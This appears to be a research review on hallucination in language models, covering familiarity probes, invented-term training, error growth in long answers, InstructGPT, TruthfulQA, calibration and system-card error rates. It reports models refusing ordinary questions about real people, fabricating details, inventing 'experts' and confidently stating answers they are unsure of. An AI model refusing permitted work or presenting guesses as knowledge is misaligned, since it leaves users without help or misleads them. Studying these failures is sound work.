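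A model can carry an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer the question. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked models from four families about real and invented Polish people and places. A simple classifier read each model's internal activity before the model began to answer. When comparing a real name with an invented one, it ranked the real one as more familiar 86–93% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the spelling did so 79% of the time. Three of the four models never refused in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, refused 62% of the time on invented names, more than half the time on real people, and only 3% of the time on real cities, so its refusals depended on the type of question as well as on familiarity.

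### Training models to recognise invented terms

If a model can already detect unfamiliar names, a little training might be enough to make it use that ability. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, tested this with HypoTermInstruct, a set of questions that often combine a real term with an invented one. Larger models wrote the example answers, which explain the real term and state that the model has no information about the invented one.

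The experiment consisted of 400 pairs of fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, starting from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version of each. One run in each pair used 68,856 ordinary instruction examples. The other replaced 13% of them with examples from HypoTermInstruct, keeping the total and all other settings the same. The topics and invented terms in the test differed from those in the training data.

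The main score counts answers that address both terms, admit that the invented one is unknown and don't deny that the real one exists. Fifteen existing models scored between 0.3% (Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters) and 21% (Llama 3.1 with 405 billion), though scores did not rise consistently with size. The table gives the median change from adding HypoTermInstruct, in percentage points:

| Starting model | Invented terms | *FActScore* | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
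|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3, pretrained | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3, tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

One test question asked about medical uses of tiny robots combined with "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", which doesn't exist. The Gemma model with ordinary training listed eight applications of the combination. The Gemma model trained with HypoTermInstruct listed uses for the robots but said it had no information about the technology. HypoTermInstruct training raised the models' explicit refusals on real terms by only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

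The gain was more than twenty times as large for Gemma as for Llama. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained a small set of added parameters and left the original models unchanged. The effect of the new data was concentrated in one type of component in Gemma but spread across nearly all types in Llama, which they suggest diluted it. This explanation remains a guess because it rests on only two models, which differ in many other ways.

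Scores on biographies of real people, measured by *FActScore*, improved by less than one point in every case. Even Gemma, which became much better at rejecting invented terms, made only slightly fewer unsupported claims about real people. Both models are small, so it is still unknown whether a larger model would learn to reject invented terms more easily or apply that habit more widely.

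## Long answers from models of increasing size

Unlike the answer to a short question, a biography can contain dozens of facts, and the later ones are often less well known than the first, so a model can begin accurately and get worse. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this decline in models of different sizes. It concluded that bigger models are less reliable, although in its own figures larger models usually made fewer unsupported claims at both the beginning and the end of an answer. The decline between the two was greater in larger models, but how much greater depends on how it is measured.

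### Start rates and relative rises

Chakrabarti tested 11 open models: six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), three Llama models (1 to 8 billion) and two OLMo models (7 and 32 billion). The prompts covered 64 biographies from FActScore, 401 topics from LongFact++ and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations. LongFact++ is an extended version of LongFact that asks for detailed answers on a wide range of subjects. The WildHallucinations subjects are ones that people had raised in real conversations with chatbots.

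Claude split each answer into atomic claims and searched the web for support. For WildHallucinations, it used a fixed set of web pages about each subject instead. *FActScore*'s original automatic check would count a true claim as unsupported if the subject's Wikipedia page omitted it, but a web search can confirm such claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked people with full internet access to check 786 claims. The original check agreed with them 70% of the time, and a check that also used Google agreed 89%. Chakrabarti did not have people check Claude's verdicts.

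Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to the verdicts for each model and test:

log-odds that a claim is unsupported = a + b × position + u

The position runs from 0 for the first claim in an answer to 1 for the last, and u accounts for some answers covering harder topics than others. If p is the probability that a claim is unsupported, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). On the curve, the start rate is the share of unsupported claims at position 0, and the relative rise is the increase from start to end divided by the start rate. For example, an increase from 10% to 15% is a relative rise of 50%.

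As model size increased, the start rate fell by a factor of up to 7, while the relative rise grew by a factor of up to 39. Chakrabarti's conclusion about reliability depends largely on the relative rise.

### What the levels show

Multiplying the start rate by one plus the relative rise gives the share of unsupported claims at the end of an answer. These are the results for Qwen3:

| Parameters | Biographies, start → end | Relative rise | LongFact++, start → end | Relative rise |
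|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97% → 99% | 2% | 63% → 72% | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 90% → 95% | 6% | 38% → 57% | 49% |
| 4 billion | 67% → 92% | 39% | 27% → 49% | 87% |
| 8 billion | 42% → 69% | 63% | 21% → 42% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 16% → 36% | 127% | 19% → 34% | 82% |
| 32 billion | 14% → 45% | 230% | 11% → 28% | 153% |

Over whole answers, the share of unsupported claims fell from 91% for the smallest model to 35% for the largest on biographies, and from 63% to 25% on LongFact++. The largest model's claims were unsupported far less often throughout its answers, and even the last claims in its biographies were unsupported less than half as often as the smallest model's first claims.

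Relative rises are misleading when models start at very different rates. In the smallest model's biographies, 97% of claims were unsupported at the start, so the rate could rise by only about 3% in relative terms before it reached 100%. If two models get worse by the same amount on the log-odds scale (b = 1), one that starts at 97% ends at 98.9%, a relative rise of 2%, while one that starts at 14% ends at 31%, a relative rise of 119%.

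The 39-fold increase is between biographies written by the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. The rate rose by 5 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 32 for the 32-billion-parameter model, a sixfold difference. On the log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, b was 0.82 and 1.65, a twofold difference.

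The log-odds figures also show that most of the growth occurred among the smaller models. On LongFact++, b rose from 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.00 for the one with 4 billion parameters, but was only 1.14 for the one with 32 billion. For Llama biographies, b was lower at 8 billion parameters (1.23) than at 1 billion (1.89). Chakrabarti argues that the decline is real because it was statistically significant in 20 of the 22 combinations of model and test for biographies and LongFact++. This is good evidence that answers get worse towards the end in models of nearly every size, but much weaker evidence that they get worse faster in larger models.

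The largest model was not always the best. On WildHallucinations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 45% to 85%, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 54% to 70%. The 32-billion-parameter model also finished its biographies worse than the 14-billion-parameter model, as the table shows. Both tests covered only a few dozen subjects, so differences between neighbouring sizes are uncertain. The percentages also depend on the subjects. *IUQ* (2026) found that models were more likely to fabricate on *FActScore*'s subjects than on LongFact's.

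The answers were also shorter than the term "long-form" suggests. The smallest Qwen3 model averaged 4.5 claims per biography and the largest 7.9. Because position is relative to answer length, the end of a larger model's answer usually came several claims later than the end of a smaller model's, by which point the larger model may already have used its best-known facts.

### Whether errors cause more errors

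An early error might also lead a model to make later ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered yes or no first and then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9,685), but when asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When the models were asked separately about the false claims they had made to justify wrong answers, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This suggests that many of these errors came from justifying an earlier answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

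GPT-4 answered 17% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that the stronger model was more prone to such errors. All 500 questions in each set had the same right answer, so a preference for saying yes or no could have produced the difference. Asking the models to think step by step made both much more accurate.

Chakrabarti looked for a similar pattern in long answers by comparing claims that followed a supported claim with claims that followed an unsupported one, or "fabrication". To reduce the effect of topic difficulty, the comparison below uses only answers that contained both kinds of claim. It covers Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters:

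| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The relative risk is the second percentage divided by the first. It rises with model size because "spontaneous" fabrications, those after a supported claim, decline by a larger proportion than those after another fabrication. The difference between the two percentages hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The smallest model's relative risk also could not have exceeded 1.35, because the second percentage cannot exceed 100.

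Unsupported claims can also cluster without causing one another. For example, a person's childhood may be less well documented than their career, so a model may make several errors in a row about it. To test whether early errors cause later ones, Zhao and colleagues planted errors in the first sentence of biographies written by GPT-4o and let the model continue. The planted errors cut the accuracy of the first sentence from 97% to 83%. The second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than usual, and the rest of the biography was no less accurate.

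GPT-4o's claims were 94.5% accurate in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% accurate in biographies of about 500. Zhao and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell mainly because the model was running out of facts it could reproduce reliably. A 200-word section on a person's career was equally accurate after a short or a long section on another topic, so the length of the preceding text wasn't the cause. But accuracy was lower when the model wrote 400 words on early life or career alone (86.0%) than when it divided the 400 words between the two topics (88.3%).

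This could explain much of Chakrabarti's result. A small model gets even the best-known facts wrong, so its accuracy has little room to fall later in the answer. A larger model gets those facts right and then moves on to rarer ones, which it recalls less reliably. But Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, so they did not show how the cause changes with model size.

Errors do spread in some tasks where a model can't run out of facts. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). The researchers then introduced errors into the finished part of an answer or corrected errors already there. Introducing errors made the next letters less accurate, and correcting errors made them more accurate, but by a smaller amount. Length also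 reduced accuracy, but almost entirely within the first 67 letters. The result may not apply to biographies, because wrong letters can obscure the rule for the whole task, while a wrong birthday has little bearing on what a model writes about someone's career.

Hallucinations don't always become more common towards the end of an answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase at later positions in WildHallucinations answers, although Chakrabarti found an increase for 10 of 11 models on prompts from the same test.

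Chakrabarti also ran every model without thinking, which probably matters. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many steps and planted errors in the earlier totals. Larger models could continue correctly for many more steps. Thinking made models less sensitive to the planted errors, but greater size did not.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

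Chakrabarti proposes another explanation for the decline, based on comparing each model with a stronger reference model, usually a larger one from the same family. For each possible next token, the disagreement is

δ = ln(probability from the tested model) − ln(probability from the reference)

Suppose the tested model must choose between two years and gives each a probability of 50%, while the reference gives them 90% and 10%. The disagreements, δ, are −0.59 and 1.61. Their average, weighted by the tested model's probabilities, is 0.51, and their variance is 1.21. The average of δ² always equals the square of the average δ plus the variance. Chakrabarti calls the variance decoding risk, because the effect of a random choice depends on which token the model picks.

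Both parts shrank as Qwen3 models grew, but the variance shrank more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. When a model began its first unsupported claim, its own uncertainty rose sharply and fell back within about a token, while the variance took three to five tokens to fall halfway back. A model can therefore appear certain again while its predictions still differ greatly from the reference.

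To test whether the variance causes unsupported claims, Chakrabarti ran the reference alongside six models. Whenever the reference assigned a high probability to a token and the tested model assigned it a much lower one, the program adjusted the tested model's next few probabilities. This typically cut the variance of the disagreement by about half without changing the average. In the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell from 35% to 13% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 22% to 9% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Across the six models, the reduction was 35–74%. The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims.

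Those figures are an upper limit because Chakrabarti chose the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results. For four of the models, the test used only about 20 answers each. The method also needs a stronger model at every step. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which supports the idea that variance matters. Still, every adjustment used information from the reference, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could avoid these errors on its own.

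A model can disagree with the reference and still be right, because the reference also makes mistakes. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the reference for the 14-billion-parameter one, but 35% of its claims in biographies were unsupported, compared with 33% for the smaller model. A reference from the same family may also share a model's errors, in which case comparing the two would miss those errors. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, the tested models' own uncertainty again faded first, but the average disagreement and the variance now faded at about the same speed. The start and end rates don't depend on the choice of reference, because Claude judged those claims.

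### The right subject with a wrong detail

As models get larger, they improve most at identifying what a question is about. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words on subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each request named three details to include, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. The instructions told models to decline if they didn't know the subject well enough.

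A program first compared each answer with a description of the subject, to see whether the model was writing about the right person or thing. If it was, a second check looked for the three details. The table compares the average for five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters with that for larger proprietary models. The first row leaves out abstentions, and the other rows cover only answers that passed the first check:

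| | 8 to 32 billion parameters | Larger proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the wrong subject | 55% | 12% |
| Details wrong or missing | 52% | 27% |
| Answers with all three details right | 13% | 41% |
| Answers with one detail wrong or missing | 34% | 40% |
| Answers with two or three wrong or missing | 53% | 19% |

Wrong subjects were 78% less common in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and wrong or missing details were about 48% less common. The two groups differ in more than size, but the same pattern appears within one release, Llama 3.1. Between its 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions, wrong subjects fell from 44% to 11%, and wrong or missing details fell from 52% to 27%.

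The comparison probably understates how much the larger models improved on details. Details are checked only for subjects the model recognises. For a small model, these are likely to be well known, while a larger model also recognises obscure subjects, whose details are harder to get right. The detail rate also includes omissions, which are not hallucinations. The automatic checks agreed with people on about 79% of subjects and 88% of details.

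### Why the remaining errors are harder to spot

In *KGHaluBench*, 68% of the larger models' flawed answers had only one of the three details wrong, compared with 39% for the small models. Someone who checks one detail at random has a one-in-three chance of finding a single error, but is certain to find an error if all three details are wrong. Robertson and colleagues warn that fluent, mostly correct answers create a "false sense of reliability".

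The decline within an answer makes spot checks even less dependable. In the biographies Chakrabarti tested, someone who checked only the first claim from the smallest Qwen3 model would find it unsupported 97% of the time and have good reason to doubt the rest. The largest model's first claim would be unsupported only 14% of the time, but its last claim would be unsupported 45% of the time. Readers of the larger model's answers would still encounter far fewer errors overall. Neither study measured whether readers notice the errors, so the effect on readers is an inference from these rates.

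Automatic detectors face a similar problem. One method, semantic entropy, involves asking a model the same question many times and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign of error. Chakrabarti found that this signal was 28–34% weaker for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. The signal for first errors was also weaker in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the smallest one. This suggests that larger models repeat their errors more consistently, although Chakrabarti did not report whether the signal also weakened for supported claims.

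Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence a better guide to which of its answers are right. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions of the same size trained to reason. The reasoning versions were much more accurate, but their confidence was less useful for telling correct parts of an answer from incorrect ones. The tasks were puzzles, code and calculations with exact answers, so the result may not apply to factual writing.

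### False information in the prompt

A stronger model can also lose more accuracy when it receives false information. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tested 18 models on 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question came with either a true passage or one of several versions containing a false statement. The last column shows how often a model explicitly corrected that statement:

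| | Accuracy with true passage | Accuracy with false passage | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% | 39% |
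| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7.2 | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% | 4% |

Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average. The largest Qwen2.5 model lost twice as many points as the smallest, but about the same share of its accuracy, because it had more right answers to lose. That doesn't explain the Qwen3 results, where the share also rose with model size. With false passages, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o-mini. These two comparisons are clearer evidence than the biographies that a stronger model can be less reliable.

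Larger Qwen models were also more likely to correct the false statement, but they did not always then reach the right answer. The largest Qwen3 model corrected the statement in 39% of its responses and then reached the right answer in 25%. GPT-5.2's low correction rate may be partly due to its short responses, which averaged 45 tokens and left little room to discuss the passage.

The test measures how models treat errors supplied by someone else, so it doesn't directly show how their own errors spread. False statements about the conditions of a problem did the most damage, while passages based on outdated scientific theories did almost none. A model that accepts false conditions may simply be following the question as given.

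A model's own failed attempts can have a similar effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that leaving such attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither external feedback nor the models' success in checking the earlier attempts eliminated the effect.

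## InstructGPT and what instruction tuning changed

OpenAI tuned three sizes of GPT-3 (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) to follow instructions and called the tuned versions InstructGPT. Comparing models with the same size and pretraining shows the effect of tuning most clearly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the tuned models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when they worked from a source text. However, InstructGPT still accepted false premises, and its made-up claims sounded more sensible than GPT-3's.

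### Three training steps

About 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, supplied the human judgements. The requests came from OpenAI's customers and the labellers.

1. For supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 requests.
2. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 requests. The reward model's scores are set up so that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for scholarly references. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance.
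3. The model answered another set of about 31,000 requests, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise this quantity:

score − 0.02 × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability after step 1)

The second term is a weak penalty for drifting far from the model's state after step 1. It subtracts only 0.14 points when an answer becomes a thousand times as likely. Training for the main version of InstructGPT also included some of the original pretraining text, because scores on several standard tests fell without it.

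According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the InstructGPT models, tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. Tuning could therefore teach the models few new facts, so most of the change must come from how they used what they had already learned.

### How labellers counted inventions

In the final tests, labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered several yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it hallucinated in a "closed-domain" task, such as a summary, where everything should come from the user's text. True additions also counted as hallucinations, so the question measured unsupported claims. Each answer got a single yes or no, so a summary with five invented details counted the same as a summary with one.

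Labellers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers to closed-domain tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's. Only about 12% of the test requests were closed-domain, so these percentages are weak evidence about the models' other answers. The comparison also favours InstructGPT, because customers had written the requests for models that follow instructions. GPT-3 often continued the text instead. For example, when asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT's rate is probably lower partly because it attempted the tasks more often.

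In OpenAI's post, the share of answers with inventions fell from 41% to 8% after supervised fine-tuning, but was 17% for InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. (The paper's figure is 21% rather than 17%, probably because it combines all three model sizes.) Labellers still preferred the answers of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

One possible reason is that labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked answers for training. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final tests. Length may also matter. The example answers that labellers wrote for their own requests averaged 38 tokens, and a model that learns to write briefly has fewer opportunities to invent something.

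People's preferences are a poor guide to truthfulness. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. But the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### What InstructGPT still made up

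Ouyang and colleagues asked both large models, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3 wrote that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment. InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, but that "some experts" believe eating socks helps the brain leave its meditative state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported such theories.

Few readers would take GPT-3's answer seriously. InstructGPT's answer reads like a careful summary, but the experts and their theories are invented, and the caveat about evidence makes them seem more real. The guidelines for the final ratings included a warning against this. In their example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the model should reject the premise rather than reply that the reason is unclear.

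Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT accepted false premises because few training requests contained any. They also think it learned to hedge because they had told labellers to reward humility. It hedged even on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. They chose their example prompts to illustrate these mistakes, so the examples don't show how common the mistakes were.

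InstructGPT's improvement on closed-domain tasks doesn't mean that tuning reduces false statements elsewhere. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that the usual tuning procedure doesn't make models more accurate and often makes them state more falsehoods.

### Popular falsehoods and larger models

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied a kind of error that pretraining encourages, which they called imitative falsehoods. If many people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts text well will give that answer a high probability. *TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions written to provoke such errors, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories.

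An answer was truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" counted as truthful. The graders therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. GPT-3 became less truthful with size, from 37% for the smallest model to 20% for the largest. Combining the two judgements shows what changed:

| GPT-3 parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
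| 350 million | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| 6.7 billion | 19% | 4% | 76% |
| 175 billion | 18% | 2% | 80% |

The largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and useful than the smallest did. It was less truthful overall because it almost never gave an uninformative answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model gave the answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

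The selection of questions exaggerates the decline. Lin and colleagues selected just over half of them by discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the 380 questions they did not filter this way, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest, compared with a fall from 0.33 to 0.21 on the full set. Scores also fell with model size in GPT-Neo/J, a family they had not used for filtering.

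TruthfulQA also includes a version of each question with one to three words changed to make it ordinary trivia in the same form. Larger models did better on these versions, so the form of the questions doesn't explain their poor results on the originals, and misconceptions are the more likely cause.

### Why tuning reversed the trend

Tuning largely reversed the trend. This table gives results from Ouyang and colleagues, who used an automatic grader. Each cell shows the share of true answers, followed by the share that were both true and informative:

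| | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31%, 19% | 22%, 19% | 28%, 25% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32%, 27% | 44%, 25% | 52%, 27% |
| InstructGPT | 30%, 29% | 48%, 46% | 71%, 69% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest model more truthful mainly by making it less informative. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in answers that were both true and informative, but it also made the model invent more information in closed-domain tasks. Whether a stage of tuning reduces hallucination therefore depends on the task.

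A likely reason for the gain is that reinforcement learning rewards answers people prefer, even when another answer is more common on the web. Labellers can spot a familiar myth much more easily than an invented detail about an obscure subject. This would explain why tuning works well on *TruthfulQA* and less well on other errors.

The wording of the prompt also affected truthfulness. One variant of the largest tuned model, trained without the extra pretraining text, gave true answers 76% of the time. Instructing it to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain raised this to 94%, but only 59% of its answers were both true and informative. In the main version of InstructGPT, the same instruction lowered truthfulness from 71% to 61%.

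Results from other developers also suggest that tuning improves truthfulness. Anthropic had trained a model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the largest versions, truthfulness improved with size, but without this training it again declined as models grew. Filtering pretraining data more heavily may also help. DeepMind's Gopher, which was distinguished by such filtering, also became more truthful at the largest sizes.

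The finding that larger models are less truthful applies to untuned models from 2021 and earlier, answering questions about misconceptions. Chatbots now get much more tuning than InstructGPT did. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. A high score today would be weak evidence that a model is truthful on other subjects.

### From evasions to wrong answers

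In a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues also found that plausible wrong answers replaced many evasions in both larger and tuned models. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, both raw and tuned, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. For several tuned models, wrong answers made up over 60% of the replies that were not correct, according to *Nature*'s news report on the study.

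According to the same report, volunteers who judged the replies accepted roughly 10–40% of the wrong ones as correct. They made this mistake on easy questions as well as hard ones.

A task's difficulty also didn't reliably predict whether a model would fail. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, describes a mismatch between the tasks people expect models to fail and the tasks models actually fail. A model that solves a hard problem may still fail at an easier one.

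The main objection is that developers had trained the chatbots of that period to answer rather than refuse. InstructGPT's labellers ranked helpfulness first. If a model learns that refusals score badly, its wrong answers reflect how its developers rewarded it, not an unavoidable effect of tuning. Results from later models support this objection, because GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 4 models guessed on only a minority of the benchmark questions they couldn't answer.

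The objection doesn't explain everything, because evasions also became rarer in larger GPT-3 models before any tuning. On *TruthfulQA*, uninformative true answers fell from 23% to 2%. Some of that change may reflect better comprehension, since small models often misunderstood the question. The same caveat applies to the "avoidant" replies in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples in which later models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, still answered questions beyond their ability instead of declining. The examples are anecdotal, so they show that the problem persisted in 2024 but not how often it occurred.

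### Confidence before and after tuning

Tuning can also worsen a model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives its answers match the share of those answers that are right. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the average gap between the two on a multiple-choice test was 0.7 percentage points before tuning and 7.4 after. GPT-4's overall ability hardly changed, as its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams was 73.7% before tuning and 74.0% after.

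The comparison doesn't show which training stage worsened calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the stages separately in smaller models. Supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration significantly, and longer fine-tuning worsened it more. RLHF afterwards did little further harm. Training only a small set of added parameters reduced the loss of calibration.

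Some of the lost calibration is easy to restore. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an Anthropic study, found that a model looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but that a single adjustment largely corrected this on several tests. The adjustment divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a "temperature" of 2.5, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. If a model gives two options 95% and 5%, they become 76% and 24%. This doesn't change the order of the options, so the tuned model had kept much of its information about which answers were likely to be right but had become too confident in the ones it ranked highest. The study warns that more intensive training might do damage that this method can't repair.

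These tests use the probabilities of multiple-choice options, which chatbot users never see. The conversation format can also distort a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own earlier output than in the same answer presented as the user's.

### Developers' own error figures

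Developers now publish error rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates have not fallen steadily. In 2025, OpenAI reported that o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses on PersonQA, an internal test with questions about people. That was about three times the rate of the earlier o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*.

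The figures that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025 come closer to everyday use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers requests like those of real ChatGPT users, with web search available:

| | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
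| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning models o3 and gpt-5-thinking made a similar number of correct claims, but incorrect claims fell from about 1.1 per answer with o3 to about 0.3 with gpt-5-thinking. The improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is less clear because gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims, so some of the fall in answers with major errors may come from making fewer claims overall.

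These percentages measure only factual errors, so they leave out claims that are true but missing from the page a model cites. They support the first half of the claim about tuning but do not test the second. They also compare finished products, which differ in pretraining and use of search as well as tuning.

Figures from different system cards may not be comparable even for the same model. For the release of GPT-5.2, AIgazine reports these results from OpenAI:

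| | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A much smaller share of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect here than in August (1.1% against 4.5%), but a larger share of its answers had a major error (7.3% against 4.8%). The prompts or the grading probably changed between the two tests, since the model is unlikely to have improved on one measure while getting worse on the other. In the newer test, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did better than both.

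Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show that a newer model can also be more willing to guess. On factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A count of incorrect claims would miss any of those answers that happened to be right.

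## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning rarely know which facts a model has already learned. If an answer contains a fact the model lacks, training still rewards the model for stating it, so a correct example can teach the model to make claims it has no basis for.

In the 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Leo Gao argued that a model trained to imitate a person who knows more than it does will guess as confidently as if it knew. The person acts on what they know without asking, and the model copies this behavior even when it lacks the information. The Decoder reported a later example from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", a model that never learned about the film in pretraining is taught to answer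 anyway.

### What imitation rewards

Suppose a labeller writes a biography with ten details, and the model knows six of them. The other four are years, and for each one the model considers 50 years equally likely. Training reduces the loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text the labeller wrote. For one of the four missing years, the loss depends on how willing the model is to name a year at all:

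| What the model does | Probability of the correct year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance 90% of the time, otherwise names a year | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| Admits ignorance half the time | 1% | 4.6 |
| Always names a year | 2% | 3.9 |
| Has memorised this year | 100% | 0 |

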